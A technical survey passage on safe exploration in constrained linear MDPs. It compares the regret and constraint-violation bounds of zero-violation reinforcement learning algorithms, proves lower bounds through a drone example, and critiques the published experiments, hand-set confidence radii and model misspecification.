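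| SLUCB-QVI, as published | $d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt K/\Delta$ | zero at every step | a safe action and its cost in every state; star-convex features | polynomial for finitely many line segments |
| NCS-LSVI, star-convex case | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K + dH^2\sqrt K/\Delta$ | zero at every step | the same | the same |
| NCS-LSVI, Local Point Assumption | the same, plus $d^2H/(r^2\iota^2)$ | zero at every step | a safe action in every state, $r$ and a lower bound on $\iota$ | can be intractable |
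| LSVI-NEW, as published | $d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt K/\Delta_c$ | zero at every step | a safe subgraph and all possible next states | grows with the number of states |
| LSVI-AE, as published | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | hard, step-wise, $H\sqrt{dK}$ | nothing, but every state must have a safe action | polynomial |
| OPDOP | $dH^3\sqrt K$ | cancelling, same order | the gap $\xi$ | grows with the number of states |
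| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K + H^2\sqrt K/\xi$ | cancelling, $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | the gap $\xi$ | polynomial |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | hard, same order | nothing | about $K^H$ backward passes per episode |
| Yu and colleagues | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K + \sqrt{dH^5K}$ | hard, same order | the full reward and cost functions after each episode | grows with $K^2$ |
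| OPSE-LCMDP | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K + d^{5/2}H^4\sqrt K/\xi$ | zero in every episode | a safe policy and its gap | polynomial |

### What the safety terms consist of

Suppose the best policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit, and the learner wants to lower it by $e$. It can do this by using the known safe policy in a fraction $e/\xi$ of episodes, which loses at most $He/\xi$ in reward. The learner therefore loses at most $H/\xi$ in reward per unit of reduction in expected cost, and this same number bounds the Lagrange multiplier. For step-wise limits the rate is $H/\Delta$, because a cautious action can reduce the reward at all later steps.

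In the corrected theorem of Roknilamouki and colleagues, the safety term is $dH^2\sqrt K/\Delta$, which is this rate times the learner's total uncertainty about costs, of order $dH\sqrt K$. The reward term is $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$, so the ratio of the safety term to the reward term is $1/(\Delta\sqrt d)$, which doesn't depend on the length of episodes or the number of them. With $\Delta = 0.3$, the safety term is larger if there are fewer than about 11 features. It is 1.5 times the reward term when $d = 5$ and a third of it when $d = 100$. These figures ignore constants, including the noise scale in the radius for costs and an unspecified constant in the radius for estimated values.

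Having many features does not imply that safety adds little regret. The reward term is large only because LSVI-UCB's analysis is not the best available. Without a safety limit, LSVI-UCB++ has a leading term of $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. The safety term is $\sqrt H/\Delta$ times that for any $d$, or about 5.8 times for $H = 3$ and $\Delta = 0.3$.

Episode-wise safety adds much more regret in the current theory. For OPSE-LCMDP, the safety term is $dH^2/\xi$ times the unconstrained term, or 150 times for $d = 5$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 0.3$. Of this, $H/\xi$ contributes a factor of 10 and $dH$ contributes the other factor of 15. The $dH$ factor comes from the learner's uncertainty about its own future uncertainty, and a better analysis might remove some or all of it. If the drone's gap were 0.3 per step, so that $\xi = 0.9$, the ratio would be 50.

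### The older lower bounds

For a multi-armed bandit with $A$ actions and a limit on expected cost, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret over $K$ rounds is at least the larger of $\sqrt{AK}$ and $1/\Delta^2$, up to constants. The $\sqrt{AK}$ term applies even without the cost limit. If one action earns about $\sqrt{A/K}$ more than the others, the learner can try each action only about $K/A$ times, which is too few to identify the best one, so it loses about $\sqrt{A/K}$ in most rounds.

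A drone example illustrates where $1/\Delta^2$ comes from. Each flight has one step and a cost limit of 0.5. Hovering earns nothing and has a known cost of $0.5 - \Delta$. Sprinting earns 1 and costs either 0.5 or $0.5 + \Delta$, but the drone doesn't know which, and its cost measurements have noise of scale 1. If the higher cost is correct, the drone may sprint at most half the time. It needs about $1/\Delta^2$ sprints to tell the two costs apart, and until then it has to act as if the higher cost were correct. If sprinting costs 0.5, the drone therefore loses at least half a unit of reward per flight during this period, for a total loss on the order of $1/\Delta^2$.

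Shi and colleagues have a similar result for MDPs. Every safe algorithm has regret of at least

$$\max\Big\{ \frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\; \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2} \Big\}$$

on some problem, provided that $K$ is at least 32 times this value. The extra factor of $H$ in the second expression reflects that a cautious choice may now lose the reward of a whole episode. With $d = 5$, $H = 3$, $K = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta_c = 0.3$, the first expression is about 66 and the second about 1.4. The second is larger only if $\Delta_c$ is below about 0.04.

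Shi and colleagues conclude from this result that regret has to depend on the gap. They are right, but their lower bound allows regret of order $dH\sqrt K + H/\Delta_c^2$, in which the gap hardly matters when $K$ is large. The upper bounds are much worse. For every zero-violation algorithm in the table, the bound multiplies $\sqrt K$ itself by $1/\Delta$ or $1/\xi$. Kitamura and colleagues noted in 2025 that this was true of every safe algorithm they knew of, and called it an open question whether the factor could be removed.

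### Why the factor can't be removed

It can't be removed in general, and a small change to the drone example shows why. Suppose sprinting costs either exactly 0.5 or $0.5 + \varepsilon$, with a much smaller difference $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt K$. To be safe in the more expensive case, the drone may sprint with probability at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \varepsilon}.$$

Not even $K$ sprints can reliably tell the two costs apart. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the probability of any event during the run differs by at most $\tfrac12$ between the two cases. A safe learner stays within the permitted probability throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the expensive case, and so with probability at least $\tfrac12 - \delta$ in the cheap one. But in the cheap case the best policy always sprints, so this caution loses at least $\varepsilon/(\Delta+\varepsilon)$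 per flight. The expected regret is therefore at least

$$\Big(\frac12 - \delta\Big)\frac{K\varepsilon}{\Delta+\varepsilon} = \Big(\frac12 - \delta\Big)\frac{\sqrt K}{\Delta + 1/\sqrt K}.$$

With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 158 for a gap of 0.3 and about 1,225 for a gap of 0.03. The older argument used $\varepsilon = \Delta$, a difference the learner can detect after about $1/\Delta^2$ flights. A smaller difference causes less regret per flight, but the learner cannot detect it during the run.

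The argument still holds if the drone chooses a throttle setting between hovering and sprinting instead of tossing a coin, so it covers step-wise limits with star-convex features. It also agrees with the refined upper bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, in which the extra factor is $(1-r_0)/\Delta$. If hovering earns a reward of $r_0$ instead of zero, moving towards it loses only $1-r_0$ times as much reward, and the lower bound is multiplied by the same factor.

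The strongest published result of this kind is from October 2026. Zuo and Stradi prove that, for episode-wise limits, every algorithm with zero violation has regret of at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\xi\rho}$$

on some problem, leaving out the problem's size. Here $\xi$ is the gap of the policy that the learner knows, and $\rho$ is the largest gap of any policy. They credit an earlier lower bound of $\sqrt K/\rho$ to a 2025 paper by Stradi and co-workers. Both papers let an adversary choose the rewards, but the drone's rewards were fixed and known, so the factor doesn't depend on having an adversary. In the drone example hovering is the safest choice available, so $\rho$ and $\xi$ are equal.

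The term $1/(\xi\rho)$ in the regret comes from finding a safer policy to fall back on. Suppose a candidate policy is either $\rho$ below the limit or $\rho$ above it. The learner needs about $1/\rho^2$ trials to tell which. To stay safe in the worse case, it can use the candidate in at most a fraction $\xi/(\xi+\rho)$ of episodes, which is less than $\xi/\rho$. The trials therefore take at least about $1/(\xi\rho)$ episodes, and the learner must use its poor starting policy in at least half of them.

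The regret of MA-OPS, the tabular algorithm from the same paper, matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and factors in the problem size. In the long run, regret therefore depends on the largest gap of any policy, not on the gap of the policy the learner starts with. The regret bounds for OPSE-LCMDP and the other algorithms for linear MDPs still depend on the starting policy's gap.

Part of Zuo and Stradi's improvement comes from more careful accounting. The 2025 analysis of S-OPS had regret of order $\sqrt K/\xi^2$ for gaps below 1, and they reduce this to $\sqrt K/\xi$ for the same algorithm. S-OPS uses the known safe policy with probability $p$ and a new policy otherwise. If the new policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the limit by $e$, the mixing rule gives

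$$p\,\xi \le (1-p)\,e .$$

The regret from using the safe policy is at most $H$ times the sum of $p$ over all episodes, which is at most $H/\xi$ times the sum of $(1-p)e$. The learner runs the new policy with probability $1-p$, so this last sum measures uncertainty that the learner reduces by running that policy, and it grows only as $\sqrt K$. The earlier proof left out the factor $1-p$ and had to account for policies that stay uncertain because the learner rarely tries them.

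### How close are the linear algorithms to optimal?

With several steps per episode, the same argument gives stronger lower bounds. Suppose hovering at any step ends the drone's mission, so it earns nothing afterwards, and sprinting has a separate unknown cost at each step. The drone must then end the mission with probability about $1/(\Delta\sqrt K)$ at each of $H$ steps, losing up to $H$ in reward each time. Over $K$ episodes, the lost reward adds up to order $H^2\sqrt K/\Delta$, provided $K$ is larger than about $H^2/\Delta^2$. The safety term in the corrected theorem for step-wise limits is $dH^2\sqrt K/\Delta$, so it can't be improved by more than a factor of order $d$.

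The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger for episode-wise limits. Suppose the drone's only risky action leads to a high-cost route with probability close to one half. After $K$ flights, the learner knows this probability to within about $1/\sqrt K$, and the expected total cost to within about $H/\sqrt K$. Multiplying the error in expected cost by the exchange rate $H/\xi$ and by $K$ episodes gives a lower bound of order $H^2\sqrt K/\xi$. The safety term for OPSE-LCMDP is larger by a factor of $d^{5/2}H^2$. Kitamura and colleagues leave a formal lower bound for their setting to future work, so nobody knows how much of this factor is avoidable.

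### Strict and relaxed safety

Comparing regret across the rows of the table is risky because a weaker safety requirement can make the learning problem itself easier. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved this for tabular problems in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They studied how much data a learner needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's, given a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. The learned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$ under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility.

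Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtain the corresponding rates for a learner that has to collect its data by acting. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and largest gap $\zeta$, the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ (relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ (strict)}.$$

The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for MDPs without a cost limit, and the strict rate matches the lower bound for learning with a generative model. Strict feasibility therefore needs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes, or 100 times as many for $H = 3$ and $\zeta = 0.3$. The exchange rate explains this ratio. A relaxed learner only has to estimate the expected cost to within about $\varepsilon$. A strict learner has to stay below the limit by a margin equal to its cost error, and each unit of margin can reduce the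 reward by $H/\zeta$. It therefore needs cost estimates that are $H/\zeta$ times as accurate, which require $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data.

These results concern the policy that the learner returns at the end, and the learner may break the limit before then. But they also restrict how low regret can be with zero violation during learning. If all $K$ policies of a run are safe, then picking one at random before each later flight is also safe, and the expected loss of this mixture is the regret divided by $K$. If a zero-violation algorithm had regret of order $\sqrt K$ with no dependence on the gap, the mixture would solve the strict problem with order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, fewer than the lower bound allows when $\zeta$ is small. So the strict lower bound is another reason why the factor $1/\zeta$ has to multiply $\sqrt K$.

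### When the learner may break the limit

Without the zero-violation requirement, the gap of the safest policy can disappear from the bound. LSVI-AE and the algorithm of Yu and colleagues have no such factor. A gap factor in an algorithm that allows violations may therefore come from the method. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), which studies linear MDPs whose features the learner has to discover, bounds regret and violation by

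$$\frac{H^3d^2K^{3/4}A^{3/2}}{\gamma}$$

up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ is the gap of some safe policy. The paper attributes the factor $1/\gamma$ to the standard analysis of primal-dual methods and proves no lower bound.

For each of the $K$ counted episodes, the algorithm also runs $2H$ more to learn the features, and the regret and violation totals leave out the rewards and costs of these extra episodes. With $H = 3$, that means six uncounted flights for every counted one. This may be fine in a simulator, but a real drone can crash during those flights too.

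A learner that starts with a safe action needs to know how far that action is below the step-wise limit. If the learner may break the limit and tries every action, the gap that matters is how far unsafe actions exceed it, because an action that exceeds the limit by $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ trials to rule out. Zuo and colleagues combine this difficulty with that of recognising actions that may lead to a state with no safe way out. They prove that regret in tabular problems must depend on this combined difficulty and on how much the total reward of safe policies varies.

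Because of that second dependence, a limit can make rewards easier to learn. Zuo and colleagues show that random transitions add at most $D^2B/4$ to the variance of a safe policy's total reward. $B$ is the largest number of random moves on any safe path, and $D$ is the largest difference in expected later reward between the possible outcomes of one of the policy's moves. If a cost limit rules out the routes with random outcomes, $B$ falls. If the total reward of every safe policy is completely predictable, their algorithm's regret grows only polylogarithmically with $K$, even when the same problem without a limit is hard.

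Even two learners with zero violation can be hard to compare, because regret measures each against the best policy under its own safety limit. Suppose a flight has two steps, and at each the drone either climbs (cost 0.9, reward 1) or glides (cost 0.1, reward 0.1). A step-wise cost limit of 0.5 forces it to glide twice, earning 0.2. An episode-wise limit of 1 lets it climb once and glide once, earning 1.1. Over 10,000 flights, a step-wise learner with zero regret earns 2,000, while an episode-wise learner with a regret of 5,000 earns 6,000.

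## What do the experiments show, and how many episodes do the bounds need?

Researchers have tested the zero-violation algorithms for linear MDPs only in small simulations, mostly of their own design. In these simulations, the algorithms never broke the limit and learned within thousands of episodes. The regret bounds give no information for that few episodes, and most of the simulations depart from the theorems' assumptions.

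### Tests with a limit on every step

Amani and colleagues ran SLUCB-QVI on random linear MDPs with $d = 5$ features, $H = 3$ steps and a cost limit of 0.5. They averaged the results over 20 runs of $K = 10{,}000$ episodes. In each state, the feature vectors formed 100 line segments starting at the safe action, which made the best action easy to find. The noise in measured costs had a scale of only 0.01.

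The experiments compared SLUCB-QVI with two versions of LSVI-UCB. One was given the costs beforehand and earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI, as expected. The other had to learn the costs and maximised $r - \lambda' c$, with the penalty $\lambda'$ set to 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. Larger penalties led to fewer violations and less reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

The penalised version is a weak baseline. It penalises all cost, including cost below the limit, so it gives up reward on safe actions and may still choose an unsafe action with high reward. Penalising only cost above the limit, as LSVI-AE does, would have made a stronger baseline.

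The random problems don't quite fit the theorem either. The theorem requires rewards and costs between 0 and 1, but Amani and colleagues drew the coefficients from a standard normal distribution, which makes many of them negative. It also requires each coefficient vector to have length at most $\sqrt d$, but a standard normal vector with five entries is longer than that 42% of the time. Each run has six such vectors, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, about 96% of runs would have at least one vector that is too long.

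They tested RSLUCB-QVI, which limits the expected cost of a random choice of action, on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous cells. The grid here has 100 cells. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. The cost of a move is its probability of ending in danger, and the limit is 0.1. Stepping straight towards a dangerous cell costs 0.9, so the limit rules it out. Walking past one costs 0.05 and is allowed, although ten such steps in a row end in danger 40% of the time.

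This experiment compared RSLUCB-QVI with CISR, a 2020 method in which a teacher intervenes to keep the agent away from danger. Across 20 agents, the two methods had similar success rates and returns. RSLUCB-QVI used 1,000 steps per episode and CISR used 10,000. Both had outside help, as CISR had the teacher and RSLUCB-QVI was given a safe action for every cell.

RSLUCB-QVI's features also helped it a lot. Amani and colleagues chose random transition coefficients and then solved linear equations for features that reproduce the true transition probabilities. With 100 cells and 100 features, these features are the transition probabilities written in different coordinates, so computing them requires already knowing how the agent moves. The run had only ten episodes, and the algorithm in the theorem keeps separate estimates for each step. That would leave ten measurements per step for 100 unknown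 coefficients, so the implementation presumably pooled data from all steps.

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on a simulated car merging at an intersection. The car has three steps to get as far as possible and has to learn how to stay in its lane. A separate collision-avoidance module, trained beforehand, rules out medium speeds at the first step, so the car must either crawl or accelerate hard. They tried exploration phases of 1, 300 and 2,000 episodes. The car never left its lane, and with 2,000 exploration episodes its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. They then removed the other car and the module, which made the action set star-convex, and regret was sublinear without any exploration phase. Neither test had a competing algorithm. (The paper gives the total number of episodes as 1,000, which can't be right for a run with 2,000 exploration episodes.)

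The theorem requires a much longer exploration phase. The simulation has $d = 6$ and $r = 0.1$, and the margin $\iota$ can't exceed the lane limit of $\tfrac13$. With $\lambda = 1$, the radius for costs is at least $\sqrt 6$, so

$$K' \ge \frac{2\cdot 6}{0.1^2}\Big(\frac{16\cdot 6}{(1/3)^2} - 1\Big) \approx 1.04 \text{ million}.$$

The car's motion isn't a linear MDP in these features. Below top speed, its next position is a linear function of position, speed and control, but a linear MDP needs the *probabilities* of next states to be linear. A control halfway between two others would then lead to each of their next positions half the time, whereas in the simulation it reliably takes the car to the midpoint. The good result therefore doesn't follow from the regret theorem. The safety result is less surprising, because the safety proof needs only linear costs, and the car's next position in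 its lane is linear in the features below top speed.

### Tests with a limit on each episode's expected total

Kitamura and colleagues ran OPSE-LCMDP in three environments, with ten random seeds in each.

| Environment | States | Actions | Steps | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tabular | 5 | 3 | 4 | Ghosh and colleagues (2024), *DOPE* |
| Media streaming | 6 | 2 | 4 | Ghosh and colleagues (2024), *DOPE* |
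| Random linear, $d = 5$ | 100 | 3 | 4 | Ghosh and colleagues (2024) |

In the streaming problem, a base station sends packets to a device using either a fast or a slow service. The station earns a reward whenever the device has at least two packets in its buffer. The fast service delivers more reliably, but the station may use it an average of at most 1.6 times in four steps.

OPSE-LCMDP and the 2024 algorithm had sublinear regret in all three environments. OPSE-LCMDP never exceeded the limit, and neither did *DOPE* in the two environments where it ran. The 2024 algorithm's total violation kept growing, which its theoretical guarantee allows. All three environments are small enough to compute the exact expected total of every policy, so the test measures the quantity that the theorem bounds. OPSE-LCMDP stopped using its known safe policy after about 10,000 episodes.

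Two details weaken the comparison. Kitamura and colleagues implemented the 2024 algorithm by modifying their own, apparently keeping the bisection in place of the original search over about $K^H$ candidates, so the test compares optimism and pessimism about costs rather than the two published algorithms. They also left *DOPE* out of the linear environment because its linear program would have at least 120,000 variables and matrices with more than $10^{10}$ entries. Most of those entries are zero and modern solvers don't store zeros, but solving a program of that size before each of many thousands of episodes would still be slow.

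### When does a regret bound become informative?

A regret bound above $HK$, the most that any learner can lose, gives no information. The published bound for SLUCB-QVI is

$$R_K \le 2H\sqrt{T\log\tfrac{dT}{\delta}} + (1+\kappa)\,\beta\,\sqrt{2dHT\log\big(1+\tfrac{K}{d\lambda}\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the larger of two expressions:

$$\sigma\sqrt{d\log\tfrac{2+2T/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,dH\sqrt{\log\tfrac{dT}{\delta}} .$$

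The theorem doesn't specify the constant $c$, so we set $c = 1$ and use the simulation's values, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $K = 10{,}000$, which give $T = 30{,}000$. We set the safety gap $\Delta$ to 0.5, the largest value possible when the limit is 0.5 and costs can't be negative.

1. The multiplier is $\kappa = 1 + 2\cdot3/0.5 = 13$.
2. The logarithm of $dT/\delta = 15{,}000{,}000$ is about 16.5, which gives $\beta \approx 15\times4.06 \approx 61$.
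3. The last square root is $\sqrt{900{,}000\times7.60}\approx 2{,}616$.
4. The second term is therefore about $14\times61\times2{,}616$, or 2.23 million. The first term adds about 4,200.

The bound totals 2.24 million, while no learner can lose more than 30,000. The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt K$ and the maximum loss as $K$, so the bound becomes the smaller of the two after about 205 million episodes, where both are about 615 million.

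The table repeats the calculation for LSVI-UCB, by setting $\kappa = 1$, and for the corrected theorem of Roknilamouki and colleagues.

| Bound | Value at $K = 10{,}000$ | Episodes until it falls below $HK$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, no limit | 0.32 million | 2.7 million |
| SLUCB-QVI, as published | 2.24 million | 205 million |
| Corrected theorem, star-convex case | 0.54 million | 7.5 million |

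A smaller constant $c$ wouldn't help at 10,000 episodes. The first expression keeps $\beta$ at 2.32 or more, so the SLUCB-QVI bound would still be at least about 89,000. In the corrected theorem, the safety term alone is about 219,000 and doesn't contain $c$.

A regret bound below $HK$ also guarantees very little. The corrected theorem needs about 1.1 billion episodes to guarantee that the average loss is at most a tenth of the maximum, which would take a drone flying one mission a minute more than 2,000 years.

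The bounds are no closer to being informative in the other experiments. For Frozen Lake, the same choices give a regret bound above $10^{14}$, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. The theorem for OPSE-LCMDP omits constants and logarithmic factors. If we set them all to 1, its largest term falls below $HK$ once $K > H^6d^5/\xi^2$. In the random linear environment, the gap $\xi$ is at most 1.28 for any policy, so this requires at least 7.8 million episodes.

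The algorithms may learn faster than the bounds guarantee, because the bounds have to cover the worst problem that meets the assumptions. The simulated problems were evidently much easier. But an operator who wants to know how a drone will do in its first 10,000 flights has to rely on simulations rather than the bounds.

### Error margins set by hand

The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, so it should be more useful than the regret bound. But it requires the prescribed radius $\beta$, which Amani and colleagues treat as a tuning parameter in their implementation.

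The reason is the large radius, $\beta = 61$. Even if all 10,000 episodes measured the same direction in feature space, it would leave an error margin of $61/\sqrt{10{,}001} \approx 0.61$, which is more than the cost limit. If the safe action has zero cost, an action with a true cost of 0.4 would have a pessimistic cost of about 1.01, and the learner could give it a weight of only about one half in a blend with the safe action. The radius is so large because SLUCB-QVI uses the same one for costs and values. A radius of 2.32 would be enough for costs alone and would leave a margin of 0.023. The algorithm of Roknilamouki and colleagues has separate radii for costs and values, so it could run with the prescribed margin for costs.

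Kitamura and colleagues also set their parameters by hand. In the random tabular environment, they set both the radius and the multiplier of the extra bonus to 1. One-hot features give $d = 15$ there, so the theory requires a radius of order $dH = 60$ and a multiplier of order $dH^2/\xi$, which is at least 150.

The experiments don't test the algorithms that the theorems cover, so the runs themselves are the only evidence that the tested algorithms are safe. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per run, and 20 runs with a rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a violation.

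The same problem arises in safe Bayesian optimisation. Its best-known method, SafeOpt, searches for the best input to an unknown function while trying only inputs classified as safe, and also relies on error margins with a radius $\beta$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that implementations often fix $\beta$ at 2, which voids the guarantee. In a test on 100 random functions, a significant proportion went outside the resulting margins. Tuning $\beta$ on a real system isn't an option, because the system's safety during tuning depends on $\beta$.

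Using the correct formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because the formula relies on an upper bound on the unknown function's norm (a measure of how large and rough the function is). *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations when that bound is wrong, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice.

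The length of the cost vector $\gamma$ plays the same role in a linear MDP. Of the radius of 2.32 above, 2.24 comes from the assumption that $\gamma$ has length at most $\sqrt d$, and only 0.09 from measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data rather than assuming a bound on it, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Nobody seems to have done the same for linear MDPs.

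### If costs are only roughly linear

A small error in the model can do more harm to safety than to reward. Suppose hovering costs 0.2 and throttle $\alpha$ has a true cost of $0.2 + 0.6\alpha^2$, but the learner assumes that cost is linear in $\alpha$. Its tasks have needed only a throttle of 0.3, and it has measured that cost 10,000 times. The measurements average 0.254, so the learner estimates a slope of 0.18 and predicts that full throttle costs 0.38. With $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the error margin is $2/\sqrt{901} \approx 0.07$. Adding this margin gives a pessimistic cost of 0.45, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the learner treats full throttle as safe even though its true cost is 0.8.

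The data does not reveal the mistake, because a line fits measurements at a single throttle perfectly. More data makes the problem worse by shrinking the margin.

A learner could guard against model error if it knew a bound $\zeta$ on how far the true costs are from some linear function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors shift the estimated cost of $\phi$ by at most $\zeta\sqrt k\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ after $k$ measurements. The learner can add this amount to the pessimistic cost, plus another $\zeta$ for the error in the new action's own cost. In the example, $\zeta$ is about 0.1, and the two additions raise the pessimistic cost of full throttle to about 0.89, which correctly rules it out.

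However, the extra margin doesn't vanish with more data. By the elliptical potential lemma, the terms $\zeta\sqrt k\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ can add up to order $\zeta K\sqrt d$ over $K$ episodes, so the bound on lost reward grows linearly in $K$. The operator also has to know $\zeta$.

Published results on imperfect linear models either leave out safety limits or allow some violation of them. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) has no cost limit, and the error term in its proof is at least $28H\sqrt d$ times the model error. With $d = 5$ and $H = 3$, that factor is about 188, so a model error of 0.01 becomes an error of about 1.9 in values that can't exceed 3.

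*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) does include constraints. It assumes that every policy's action values are within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, and estimates them from $m$ simulated runs for each of a few chosen state-action pairs. The part of the error bound due to sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The part due to the linear approximation is $(\sqrt d + 1)\varepsilon$, or about $3.2\varepsilon$ for $d = 5$, and more runs don't reduce it. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) also assumes linear action values but not linear transitions, and the learner must have a simulator that can return to states it has already visited.

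Another approach requires the model to be accurate only on average. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the average error, and the averages of its powers up to the fourth, over the states and actions that any policy visits. This suits regret, which is a sum, much better than it suits a limit on each step. If costs met the same condition with an average error of 0.1, an action could have a predicted cost of 0 and a true cost of 1, as long as no policy took it more than once in 10,000 steps. That would allow about three violations in 10,000 three-step flights.

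As of late 2026, there seems to be no published algorithm for linear MDPs that guarantees zero violation with an imperfect model.

### Features from sensors

All the algorithms for linear MDPs described so far take the feature map as given for every state, or learn it while accepting violations. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021), a robot observes features only within the range of its sensors. The algorithm, SPO-LF, assumes that the robot's moves are deterministic and that it knows where each action takes it, but the robot has to learn how the features determine reward and safety. It treats a state as safe only if it can also get there and back through safe states, which keeps it out of places like the canyon.

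At first the robot often got stuck in a low-reward state, much like a learner that applies the ordinary optimistic rule inside its estimated safe set. Wachi and colleagues therefore added a rule that when the most promising next state isn't yet certified as safe, the robot heads for the safe state it is most uncertain about.

In tests on a 25 × 25 grid with five random features per cell, a view of 7 × 7 cells and ten initial safety measurements, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions. A similar learner that ignored safety took 3.4 on average, and a random one took 49. The older safe methods in the comparison used Gaussian processes, which are much slower, and didn't finish in a reasonable time on a 150 × 150 grid.

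The second test used Safety-Gym, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. The features came from simulated laser measurements of distance, and every method received 40 initial measurements. In 200 runs, SPO-LF earned about as much reward as three deep reinforcement learning methods with cost constraints. It took no unsafe actions, while all three other methods did. This is the strongest experimental evidence for safety in any of these papers, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per run.

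The theory is less convincing because the safety proof looks incomplete. The radius for SPO-LF contains no factor of $\sqrt d$ and doesn't grow with the number of measurements. Such a radius normally holds for a single prediction from data chosen in advance, but the robot decides where to measure based on earlier results. Wachi and colleagues had to divide the Safety-Gym environment into a 50 × 50 grid, and they call their method "still far from practical" for continuous states and actions.

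### Who supplies the safe action, and what does $\delta$ cover?

In every test of a zero-violation algorithm, the designers could supply a safe choice because they had built the environment. A learner without one has to accept some violations at first. For finite state spaces, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an estimation phase that may break the limit, followed by a phase with zero violation. The length of the estimation phase grows with $H^4S^2A$, which is 25 million for 100 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, before any other factors.

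Even with a safe action, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\delta$ for the whole run. The theorems do not bound the damage in the remaining runs, where the learner could exceed the safety limit in every episode. If an operator trains 100 drones independently and each has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

Lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the SLUCB-QVI radius only from 61 to 76. But $\delta$ covers only bad luck with random measurements and transitions, not the chance that the features leave out something that affects the cost, such as ice on the rotors.
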